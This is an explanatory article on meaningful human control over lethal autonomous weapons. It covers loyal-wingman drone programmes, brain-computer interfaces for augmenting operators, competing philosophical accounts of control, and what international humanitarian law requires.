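# Meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons and the augmentation of their operators

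## What are autonomous weapons, and what would it mean to augment their operators?

A lethal autonomous weapon system ("autonomous weapon") identifies, selects and engages targets itself once a person has activated it. Many states, lawyers and philosophers hold that such weapons must stay under meaningful human control, by which they mean human involvement good enough to keep the weapon's use lawful and a person responsible for it. Governments have discussed the matter in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules.

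Autonomous weapons may act faster than a person can follow, so some military planners propose augmenting the operator, the person who activates, supervises or can stop the weapon. This could be done with a drug or a wearable device, but most interest is in brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition concerns what a weapon does, not what it looks like. To identify is to recognise an object as a certain kind of thing, such as a tank. To select is to pick a particular tank to attack, and to engage is to fire at it. In an autonomous weapon, sensors gather data, software compares the data with target characteristics that somebody set in advance, and a match can start an attack. As a result, the person operating the weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news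 channel A News reports in its account of the Geneva talks. A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence. One example is a missile that uses much older electronics to home in on any radar signal from a stored list.

A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper has nobody aboard, but it does not meet the definition because its crew, often on another continent, watch the video, decide what to hit and fire. Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition too. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel, which sifts intelligence data and proposes targets, many of them buildings. Officers then decide whether to strike. How meaningful those decisions are when the proposals come quickly is a separate and difficult question.

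People who work on autonomous weapons describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking it.

An operator *in the loop* must order each attack. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built for the Australian air force, worked this way in a bombing test, made public in December 2026, over a California range. The aircraft found its own way to a good release point. But it could not drop the bomb until its operator authorised it, according to New Atlas' *Boeing’s Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California*.

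An operator *on the loop* supervises and can stop an attack that the machine has begun. In its automatic mode, for example, the American Patriot air-defence system fires at whatever its software classifies as a threat unless the crew intervene. The US Defense Department calls such weapons "operator-supervised" and requires that operators be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Still, Patriot crews have failed to override the system when it misclassified friendly aircraft as enemy ones. The political scientist Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, thinks this was probably because they trusted the machine too much.

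An operator *out of the loop* has no part in the attack after activation. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a small winged munition that can circle over an area for hours, searching for the emissions of air-defence radars. When it finds a radar, it dives on it without anyone approving that particular target.

Strictly speaking, the Ghost Bat in that test was not an autonomous weapon, because a human decided to engage. But that authorisation was the only thing keeping it outside the definition, and an air force could drop the step without building a different aircraft. Some in the industry have imagined doing so. Enemark reports that Jon Norman, a vice president at the arms maker Raytheon, told an air show in 2022 that AI might let a pilot send armed drones close to an enemy position and "have them just fire at will".

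### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, covers all of these weapons whether or not the Geneva talks produce a treaty. Four of its duties come up repeatedly in the debate.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and may attack only the former.
- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
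- **Precautions.** They must take feasible steps to spare civilians. These include checking what the target is, and calling the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.
- **Weapon review.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules. (Article 36 is also the name of a British campaign group, which brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate.)

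The duty to take precautions matters most for what follows, because calling off an attack takes time. If a bus drives into view as a missile approaches its target, a person has only the seconds before impact to notice the bus, decide to stop the missile, and get a command to it.

### Kinds of augmentation

Augmentation, which many sources call "enhancement", means raising a healthy person's abilities above their usual level with a drug, a device or an implant. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes it from treatment by whether a person needs the intervention to be healthy. The same implant can therefore be treatment for a paralysed veteran who uses it to move a robotic arm and augmentation for a healthy pilot. Plenty of sleep and decent food also improve a pilot's awareness and decisions,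 but they don't count as augmentation.

Drugs are the oldest kind of augmentation. Britain's Royal Air Force issued the amphetamine Benzedrine to bomber and other crews in the Second World War to keep them awake on long missions. The US Air Force authorised a related drug, dextroamphetamine, in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War, and later switched to the alertness drug modafinil because of worries about addiction and impaired judgement. Enemark, who recounts this history, argues that drugs act too slowly to be of use at very short notice, and that alertness alone may not be enough for someone supervising several machines.

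Brain stimulation sends energy into the brain to change how its cells behave. Doctors can do this through electrodes deep in the brain, or from outside the skull with electric currents, magnetic fields or ultrasound. Armed forces hope it will sharpen alertness, concentration and memory, and help recruits learn skills faster.

Devices that monitor mental workload differ from most other augmentations because they do not make the operator more capable. They measure brain activity and other signs of strain so that a person or a machine can react before performance drops. The design for Britain's Tempest fighter reportedly includes sensors in the pilot's helmet, and the aircraft's AI could take over if they showed that the pilot was overwhelmed by stress or had passed out. This may well save the pilot's life, but it also reduces the pilot's control when the fight is hardest, which is awkward for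 anyone who wants augmentation to preserve human control.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) goes further than any of these, since it gives the operator a new channel to the machine. It works in a cycle:

1. **Signal.** Active brain cells produce tiny electrical currents, and electrodes pick them up.
2. **Decoding.** Software filters out noise, such as the traces of blinking or a clenched jaw, and compares what is left with patterns it has learned from earlier recordings, usually of the same person. From this it estimates which of a limited set of commands the signal stands for.
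3. **Command.** The device passes that command to the machine: turn left, track this object, stop.
4. **Feedback.** The user perceives what the machine did, normally by looking at it, and responds.

BCIs appeal to militaries because the first three steps require no muscle movement. An operator with a joystick or touchscreen must decide and then move a hand, which takes time. Decoding is the weak point because it yields an estimate, and a wrong estimate becomes a wrong command. A BCI that is quick but often mistaken could therefore be worse than a button.

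BCIs differ in three ways that matter for weapons. The most obvious is where the electrodes sit. *Worn* devices rest on the scalp, usually in a cap or headband. They need no surgery, but the skull weakens the signals they pick up. *Implanted* devices lie on the brain's surface or inside its tissue. They read brain activity far more precisely but require surgery. Surgeons can also thread electrodes into place near the brain through existing medical hardware such as stents, without opening the skull. Mantellassi and Madziwa class these devices as partially invasive.

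BCIs also differ in the direction information flows. A *one-way* device usually only reads the brain, and the user still relies on eyes and ears for feedback. A *two-way* device also stimulates the brain, so data from the machine arrives without passing through the senses. Enemark defines a BCI as working in both directions, so what he says about data flowing into a pilot's head does not automatically apply to a cap that only reads signals.

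BCIs also differ in what they read. An *active* BCI reads a command that the user forms deliberately, for example by imagining a movement of the right hand, which the software has learned to treat as "stop". A *reactive* BCI reads the brain's response to an outside stimulus, such as a flash or an image. Often the user attends to the stimulus on purpose, for instance to pick out a letter on a screen as it lights up. But a device can also detect a response before the user is aware of it, which is the possibility that matters most for weapons. Suppose something in a drone's video looks wrong, and the operator's brain responds a moment before the operator could say what it was. A reactive device could flag the image, or even halt the strike, on that response alone. This might save time, but it is much less clear than with an active device that the operator has decided anything.

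All of this is at an early stage in military use. Mantellassi and Madziwa write that the research is mostly confined to laboratories in a few countries and is well behind civilian medicine. They still count the control of uncrewed vehicles among the most probable military uses of BCIs, and as a key reason armed forces fund the work.

### One pilot and five drones

The best example of autonomous weapons combined with augmentation is the "loyal wingman", an armed, AI-enabled drone that flies alongside a crewed fighter. The War Zone's *New Details On The Secretive Air Force Plan* described in 2022 how a fighter pilot would go into battle with as many as five drones under limited control, which could fire weapons, gather intelligence, jam communications or serve as decoys. Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force Secretary, compared the pilot to a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football.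 The pilot would not steer the drones, but might tell them to fly in a certain direction and search for certain kinds of object, and step in when something needed a human.

Enemark gives two reasons for putting the supervisor in a nearby cockpit instead of a distant ground station. A short radio link is harder for an enemy to jam than a long one. Signals sent by satellite between continents also arrive a few seconds late, so a distant supervisor may not be able to respond in time if a civilian walks into the target area.

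These aircraft already exist in the American Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. Its first two models, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flying in August and October 2025, and both companies won production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* gives a more recent target of 500 by 2032 and 1,000 eventually. The first generation is for air-to-air combat, with ground strike planned for later versions, according to FlightGlobal's *USAF begins weapons integration on Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype*. The civilians most at risk from the first generation would therefore be those aboard an airliner that the software mistook for a military aircraft.

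Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that the YFQ-44A drone fired an inert air-to-air missile at a virtual target in July 2026. Anduril's software received the target's track, and an operator then gave the aircraft its task. In November, the YFQ-42A fired a missile from its internal weapons bay, which Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, calls a first for a drone of this type.

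Australia's MQ-28 had already fired a missile at a target drone in December 2025, while a crewed Super Hornet fighter fed it targeting data and an early-warning aircraft provided command and control, according to Defense News' *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026). In the later bombing test, a Boeing operator at a ground control station authorised the release (Newdick and Rogoway, *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*, 2026). Australia has contracted for 18 of the aircraft and expects to have ten in operation by 2028. Its defence industry minister has spoken of at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed one.

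Both programmes officially keep a human in the loop for weapons, but the American wording is ambiguous. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the official release on the July shot, the U.S. Air Force promises that the decision to release a weapon stays exclusively with a human operator. In the same release, General Dale White says that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the parameters describe one shot at one target that the pilot has chosen. If a pilot may instead define a type of target and an area of airspace, the arrangement looks more like on-the-loop supervision. The release does not specify which is meant. Enemark, writing before these tests, thought that American loyal wingmen would fall into the Pentagon's operator-supervised category.

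Pilots are already on the loop for flying drones, as opposed to firing their weapons. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* uses that term for a 2025 demonstration in which an F-22 pilot managed a drone and could intervene, but did not approve each action. In October 2026 another F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. That test involved one drone and no live weapon, and commanding five is still an aspiration. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists weapons authorisation among the things the Air Force has yet to work out, along with what a drone should do when jamming cuts it off from its pilot.

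The pilot supervising the drones must also fly a fighter. In SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, a General Atomics vice president admits that it is really hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and working its weapons. Newer tests have replaced the tablet with software that runs on the F-22 itself. Better displays will help up to a point, but the director of Boeing's drone-teaming programme has acknowledged that data from the drones might overload the person who receives it. For example, five drones could each propose targets within the same few seconds, and one of the targets could be a mislabelled airliner.

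An air force in that position could let the machines decide more and give up some of the control it has promised to keep. Or it could slow the machines to a human pace and risk losing to an enemy that does not slow its own. Enemark considers whether the air force should instead leave the machines as they are and augment its pilots so that they can keep up.

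## What makes human control of a weapon meaningful?

Suppose a fighter pilot is supervising five armed drones when the software on one of them labels an airliner as an enemy bomber. The drone will fire in four seconds unless the pilot cancels the attack. The pilot's display shows a symbol marked "hostile" and a button for cancelling. The airliner is broadcasting a code that identifies it as civilian, but the display does not show the code.

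The pilot has some control over this drone, because pressing the button would stop it. Almost no one who writes about autonomous weapons thinks this is enough. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that writers settled on the word "meaningful" because people now have to supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. They agree much less on what the pilot lacks. It could be time or information, or perhaps someone else made the important decisions before the aircraft took off.

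### More than pressing a button

When the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, a promise of plain "human control" had begun to look too easy to keep. A British defence minister had told parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the strength of its own sensors, provided that its control system properly assessed the legal requirements. Both could be true at once, since somebody always sets some of the limits of a weapon's mission. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore listed what else each individual attack requires:

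- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why the system has proposed this particular target.
- **Action.** A person does something to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Article 36 insists on human control because of the kind of judgement the law of war requires. The proportionality rule, for example, gives no formula for deciding when civilian harm is excessive. The Ministry had treated this as a difficult problem for a machine to solve. Article 36 replied that no machine could solve it, however good its software, because the rules get their force from people who could break them and choose not to.

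The four-second pilot fails the action test because the drone will fire if the pilot does nothing. If the air force altered the drone to fire only when the pilot pressed "approve", the pilot would have to act, but still wouldn't know why the software classified the aircraft as hostile. A pilot who approved anyway would be pressing a button on a computer's instructions, which Article 36 (2015) later ruled out.

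Roff and Moyes, who was Article 36's managing partner, develop the same idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They treat "meaningful" as a placeholder for a form of control that states still have to work out. They say the technology should be predictable, reliable, and transparent enough for users to find out what it is doing and why. Users also need accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings. Somebody must act while that information is still current and be able to intervene in time, and people must answer for what they do or fail to do.

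"Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Where a system works faster than people can, Roff and Moyes accept that another machine might intervene. In the example, a separate program could hold fire whenever the target is broadcasting a civilian code. This sensible safeguard would probably save the airliner, but it is human control only in the sense that a person thought of it beforehand.

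Neither list defines how much is enough. Article 36 requires "adequate" information, and Roff and Moyes require sufficient predictability, transparency and so on, though they admit that sufficiency may be hard to specify. If the display did show the airliner's speed, height and civilian code, but the pilot had four seconds to take them in, neither list would settle whether the pilot had adequate information. Roff and Moyes would answer that drawing the line is a political choice for states, and that a framework without numbers can still show which weapons are worse than others.

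### The weapons that soldiers already use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, consider how much control is needed by looking at weapons that few people object to. A pilot who fires at an enemy fighter beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide. The pilot sees the target only through sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre think this pilot plainly has meaningful control.

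They contrast the pilot with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, firing a weapon each time. That person acts but knows nothing about what the weapon will hit. The pilot combines the sensor readings with knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. From cases like these they draw three components of meaningful control:

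1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

On this account, four seconds might be enough for control if the display shows the aircraft's track and civilian code and the pilot has had plenty of practice at reading them. If the pilot has only a symbol marked "hostile" to go on, their position is close to that of the person with the light bulb.

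Horowitz and Scharre also oppose requiring an abort option. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group that wants limits on military robots, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and some means of rapidly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that requiring a means of suspension would outlaw classes of weapons going back to the sling, because a stone can't be stopped once it is released. They add that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a person approving each shot, and that these have caused little controversy in decades of use.

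The sling is a weaker precedent than it looks, because somebody who throws a stone has already picked the person it is meant to hit. With an autonomous weapon, nobody has picked the target, so the chance to cancel may be the only point at which anybody considers the airliner. Existing practice may also be a poor standard in general. Roff and Moyes leave open how far it should shape expectations, given that human control over today's weapons already has limits. Horowitz and Scharre answer this general worry fairly well by arguing that a standard armies have never met does little to show what is new about autonomy. Their argument does not address the narrower point about who picks the target.

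### Blame and dignity

One reason to care whether the pilot really decides is to save the passengers, but a sufficiently accurate machine might save more of them than a person would. Two further arguments for human control would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than the pilot.

One concerns the *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed because a machine made the decision. Suppose the drone shoots the airliner down. The pilot had only four seconds and an uninformative symbol to go on. The commander who sent the drones had test results showing that they were reliable. The programmers knew that the software sometimes confused large aircraft, but they did their work years earlier and expected the pilot to catch mistakes. To convict somebody of a serious crime, a court normally needs one person who both caused the harm and had the required intent or knowledge.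 Here the knowledge and the action are separated, and punishing the drone would serve no purpose.

The air force could try to close the gap by declaring that the supervising pilot answers for whatever the drones do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, warn that blame without real control is unfair and may be hard for courts to enforce. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Making the state pay compensation regardless of fault would be fairer and would help the victims' families, but it would not mark anybody's conduct as criminal.

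Some philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap exists. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where they can establish that the killing would be permissible, and that one who uses it in other cases is responsible for the result. This argument covers reckless commanders but is less convincing for a commander who checked carefully before the situation changed. Still, wars have always involved honest mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, and a rare mistake by a well-tested drone may be no different. The gap would become serious if such cases were routine, or if armed forces arranged their work so that nobody knew enough to be guilty.

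The other argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even when it would decide correctly, because this violates the person's dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this concern in a 2013 report. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even in war, people must acknowledge one another as persons, and that a decision to kill has to be compatible with that relationship. He finds it profoundly disrespectful that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in an important sense nobody has decided whether the target should live or die.

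On the dignity argument, it would be wrong for the drone to destroy even a real bomber with an enemy crew aboard, unless a person had decided on it. On safety grounds alone, the only thing wrong in the example would be that the aircraft was an airliner. A cancel button does little to meet the dignity objection, since a pilot who fails to press it within four seconds may not have decided anything.

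Burri replies that a lion shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it, and that the same goes for a robot following its program. Defenders of the dignity argument answer that deciding to kill requires appreciating what a human life is worth, as well as checking that the target is legitimate. Artillery is a harder comparison for them, because a crew shelling a position beyond the horizon never considers the soldiers there individually, and it is not obvious why death in a barrage would be more dignified than death by drone. A defender could say that the gunners at least decided to shell that position at that time. But then dignity may require only that a person decide on each attack, which is roughly what Article 36 already wanted.

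### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a much fuller philosophical theory, which starts from the older question of when people are responsible for their actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered in 1998 that a person needs *guidance control* over an action. A person can have this control even if prior causes determine their actions, but the process that led to the action must meet two conditions.

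- **The process responds to reasons.** In a broad enough range of situations with a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise the reason and act on it. A man with agoraphobia who sees somebody hurt in the street, knows that he should help and cannot make himself go outside fails this condition.
- **The process is the person's own.** The person has taken responsibility for it, knowing that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them accordingly. Somebody who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has done this, and cannot blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing has not.

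Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a single mind to everything between a human decision and its effect, including the weapon, its software, and the people who built and deployed it. Their version of responsiveness to reasons is *tracking*, and their version of ownership is *tracing*.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is what the system *would* do if things were different, an idea they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P stand for "this aircraft is civilian". The drone's software tracks P if:

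1. were P true, the software would classify the aircraft as civilian; and
2. were P false, it would not.

The drone's conduct must then vary in the same way, so that it holds fire whenever the relevant people would have decisive reason to. An image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows how a system can fail. It was reliable, but only because it detected snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

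Suppose the drone's software ignores civilian codes and labels anything large that flies towards a defended area as a bomber. The drone then fails the tracking condition, even when the aircraft really is a bomber, because it would also have fired on an airliner. So a run of correct attacks does not prove that a weapon is under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept, however, that a weapon need not be perfect and that somebody may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability.

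To meet the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. If the programmers know the software's weaknesses but leave responsibility to the air force, while the officers accept responsibility but overrate the software, nobody meets the condition. A responsibility gap can therefore arise even though nobody intends to misuse the weapon.

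The word "tracing" comes from cases in which responsibility leads back to an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but they are responsible because they chose to drink. The pilot could likewise be responsible for the airliner even if four seconds were too few. On this view, operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who knew that the drones gave four seconds' warning and a bare label, and freely took off with five of them, bears some responsibility. If the manufacturer hid the problem, responsibility leads back to the manufacturer.

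Neither condition requires anybody to press a button, so a weapon that nobody supervises could in principle be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought in 2018, however, that the robots of the time could not track the relevant reasons in the disorder of a real battlefield. They also argue that NATO's targeting procedures are not enough by themselves. A procedure can require commanders to assess a weapon's software, vulnerability to hacking and fitness for a particular battlefield, but it cannot guarantee that they understand what they are assessing.

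Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory does not settle whose reasons a weapon must track. Suppose the pilot wants to spare any doubtful aircraft, but the air force has set the software to treat every unidentified aircraft in the zone as hostile. The drone tracks the air force's reasons and not the pilot's, and it is unclear whether the drone is then under control. They even accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions for control. They reply that control is necessary for using a weapon well but does not guarantee it, and that such a commander is at least clearly to blame. This is coherent, but it means that control in their sense may not protect the people on the airliner.

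Reasons can also fail to single out one answer, which is the difficulty the title of Kozlovski's paper refers to. If the evidence is evenly divided on whether an aircraft is an airliner or a bomber, thoughtful people might decide either way, and there is nothing definite for the drone to track.

### Three jobs for the operator

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) derive three roles for a person from the reasons for wanting human control. As a *fail-safe actor*, the person helps to prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. As an *accountability attractor*, the person secures the legal conditions for holding somebody responsible if the weapon's actions break the law. As a *moral agency enactor*, the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect the lives, bodies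 and property of people, including enemy soldiers.

The pilot with four seconds to decide does badly in all three roles. The pilot cannot check the label and did not choose the target. People may well blame the pilot, but Amoroso and Tamburrini require conditions that would justify the blame, and this case does not meet them.

They also argue that no single arrangement suits every weapon. An armed force might confine a weapon to certain targets, a fixed area and a fixed period, but civilians can enter the area after launch. Banning machines from selecting any targets would secure all three roles, but would mean giving up missile defences that put few civilians at risk. Having a person supervise with a veto encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, and the supervision becomes a formality as weapons get faster.

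One proposal is to match the degree of control to the weapon and its surroundings. By default, a person would choose each target, and states would agree on exceptions. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles could be an exception, with a person only supervising it. A drone that attacks crewed aircraft near an air route would hardly qualify, so the air force should never have left the pilot only four seconds to act.

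This default would make the air force slower than an enemy that did not observe it, and the air force might lose aircraft and pilots as a result. The default also binds nobody until states agree to adopt it, which the Geneva talks have yet to achieve, although Amoroso and Tamburrini could say that a cautious default is most useful while states are still arguing.

### Decisions made before take-off

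Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, shifts attention from the pilot to the *deployer*, the person who decides to use the weapon. He surveyed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and found that most of their demands fit into five elements, which follow the order in which armed forces plan an attack:

1. **Awareness.** The deployer understands the weapon, its surroundings and how the two will interact, including what the enemy might do to interfere.
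2. **Weaponeering.** This is the military term for choosing the means of attack. The deployer can decide not to use the autonomous weapon, which Kwik considers the most powerful form of control there is.
3. **Context control.** The deployer limits the weapon's targets, area and operating time, or keeps civilians away. A live link may also let an operator intervene during the attack.
4. **Prediction.** Awareness and context control together allow the deployer to foresee what the weapon is likely to do.
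5. **Accountability.** If the other elements are in place, the deployer can fairly answer for the outcome.

On Kwik's account, the deployer could have acted long before the four seconds began. The day before, the deployer could have found out that the software ignores civilian codes, then chosen different aircraft, kept the drones away from the air route, or arranged for the route to be closed. A deployer who knew all this and sent the drones anyway leaves no responsibility gap. Awareness and prediction give the deployer the knowledge that blame requires, and choosing the weapon and its limits is the act that caused the deaths.

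This seems right about careless deployers, and careful ones would often prevent the emergency. But it assumes that the deployer can understand the software. A peer reviewer of Kwik's paper suggested that he may underestimate how far artificial intelligence is a "black box", whose reasoning people cannot follow. Kwik answers that a deployer who does not understand a weapon should restrict it tightly or not use it. This is good advice, but an air force that is losing would find it hard to follow.

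Kwik could not settle whether the live link is essential. His sources did not explicitly object to most of the elements, but they disagreed about this one. Some insist that people must take part in real time, while others deny that the law strictly requires it.

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military targeting, objects that the debate pays too little attention to how military operations work. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, she argues that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore this context. Armed forces spread control across a long targeting process, in which analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders each make some of the decisions about an attack. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it. If meaningful control required the person who releases the weapon to know everything about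 the target, many ordinary air strikes would lack it.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes control as emerging from several people acting at different moments. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* proposes looking for human judgement throughout a weapon's life cycle, including its development.

If control is spread over enough people, each may assume that somebody else has checked for airliners, and none of them may have control. Roff and Moyes accept that control is exercised through design, use and accountability, but they still insist on a person's judgement about each attack. A general's approval of the campaign would not satisfy them. They worry that armed forces will otherwise stretch the word "attack" until one decision covers many strikes over a wide area.

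In 2023, the Australian philosopher Kate Devitt argued for speaking of "meaningful human command" instead of "meaningful human control". Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. A commander could similarly write an "advance control directive", taking time beforehand to decide what autonomous systems may do in situations too fast for anybody to follow. For example, the directive might forbid attacks on any aircraft broadcasting a civilian code.

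Deciding in advance has the clear advantage of giving people time to think, but it requires somebody to foresee the situation. A rule about codes would not help if the airliner's transmitter had failed, while a pilot might notice that the aircraft was keeping to a normal air route at a normal height. The medical comparison is also imperfect, since patients make directives about themselves and a commander's directive would govern what happens to other people. If someone must be able to depart from the directive when it fits badly, that decision again falls to a pilot with four seconds to make it.

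### What the control is for

The accounts give quite different verdicts on the example:

| Account | Who needs control? | Must a person order each attack? | Does the four-second pilot have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Operator and planners | Yes | No: the drone fires unprompted and the label explains nothing |
| Roff and Moyes | People at the level of the attack, supported by designers and superiors | Yes, though one attack may include several targets | Doubtful: the software is opaque and the time may be too short |
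| Horowitz and Scharre | Operators and commanders, each for their own part | No | Not with a bare label, but perhaps with better information and training |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Any suitable person in the chain | No | No: the drone would fire on airliners and bombers alike |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Usually the operator | Usually | No: a person should have chosen the target |
| Kwik | The deployer | Left open | Control depends mostly on decisions before take-off |

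Some of this disagreement arises because people want control for different reasons. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that policies rely heavily on human control although people can exert it in many ways. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where she works, she wants a clear classification of the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. In earlier work she distinguished five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent, and public trust in institutions. She noted that the mere appearance of control might be enough for public trust.

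Safety, responsibility and dignity are the most important reasons for human control of weapons, and they can require people at different stages. Testing is needed to find where a person would improve safety most. If pilots given four seconds to cancel an attack stopped more correct attacks than mistaken ones and rarely saved an airliner, an air force that cared only about safety might do better to remove the button and restrict where the drones fly. Responsibility could rest with someone who understood the drones and deployed them the day before. On most versions of the dignity argument, a person must make the final decision to kill, whether or not that person is good at recognising airliners.

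An air force that promises meaningful human control without deciding what that control is for could therefore keep a pilot in the loop for safety and end up with a less safe system. The purpose also affects how much a faster pilot would help. Extra speed could matter a great deal if the pilot is there to save the passengers, but much less if the air force only needs someone who can fairly be held responsible for sending the drones.

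## What human control does the law of war require?

No treaty in force contains the phrase "meaningful human control" or explicitly requires a person to control a weapon. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, whose drafters could assume that people chose the targets. Article 57 places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" without stating that they must be human.

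The obvious place for a new rule is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. But its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new protocol, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* points out. Lawyers who think the law already requires human control therefore have to derive that requirement from older, more general rules.

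### How the existing rules lead to a person

IHL binds states and people. A drone cannot owe a duty or stand trial, so when it attacks, somebody must still comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Complying with these rules, especially proportionality, requires judgement. A commander's judgement protects people only if the weapon then does roughly what the commander intended. If a commander approves an attack on enemy bombers and the drones shoot down an airliner, nobody has judged the attack that took place.

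The people who use a weapon must therefore be able to foresee, direct and limit its effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes this view on the basis of existing rules, but does not conclude that somebody must steer or watch the weapon. In the last week of expert talks in Geneva, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, its delegation agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

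This makes a strong case for human decisions before launch and a weaker one for human involvement during the attack. If a commander has closed the airspace to civilian traffic, confirmed that the airlines are complying, and limited the drones to one hour over a small area, every judgement the law requires might be complete before take-off. Norway's delegation argued that judgements made in advance will sometimes, but not always, be enough, because Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians. If an airliner in difficulty strays into the closed area half an hour after take-off, the commander's judgement no longer fits the situation.

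### The view that existing law is enough

Israel's delegation argued that international humanitarian law requires attacks to comply with the law but leaves armed forces free to choose how they achieve this. They could exercise their judgement when they design the weapon, set its limits, plan the mission or switch the weapon on. Israel therefore objected to wording that could require a person to determine whether each use is lawful. Australia likewise treats control as a means of complying with the law rather than a separate obligation.

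According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published at the US military academy at West Point, the American delegation regularly argues that international humanitarian law already requires human judgement where it matters most, and that commanders, operators, and the people who design or approve the weapons remain accountable. It also argues that a fixed standard of control would handicap American forces against adversaries who face no such limit. This last argument may be a good reason not to sign a new treaty, but it is not evidence of what current law requires.

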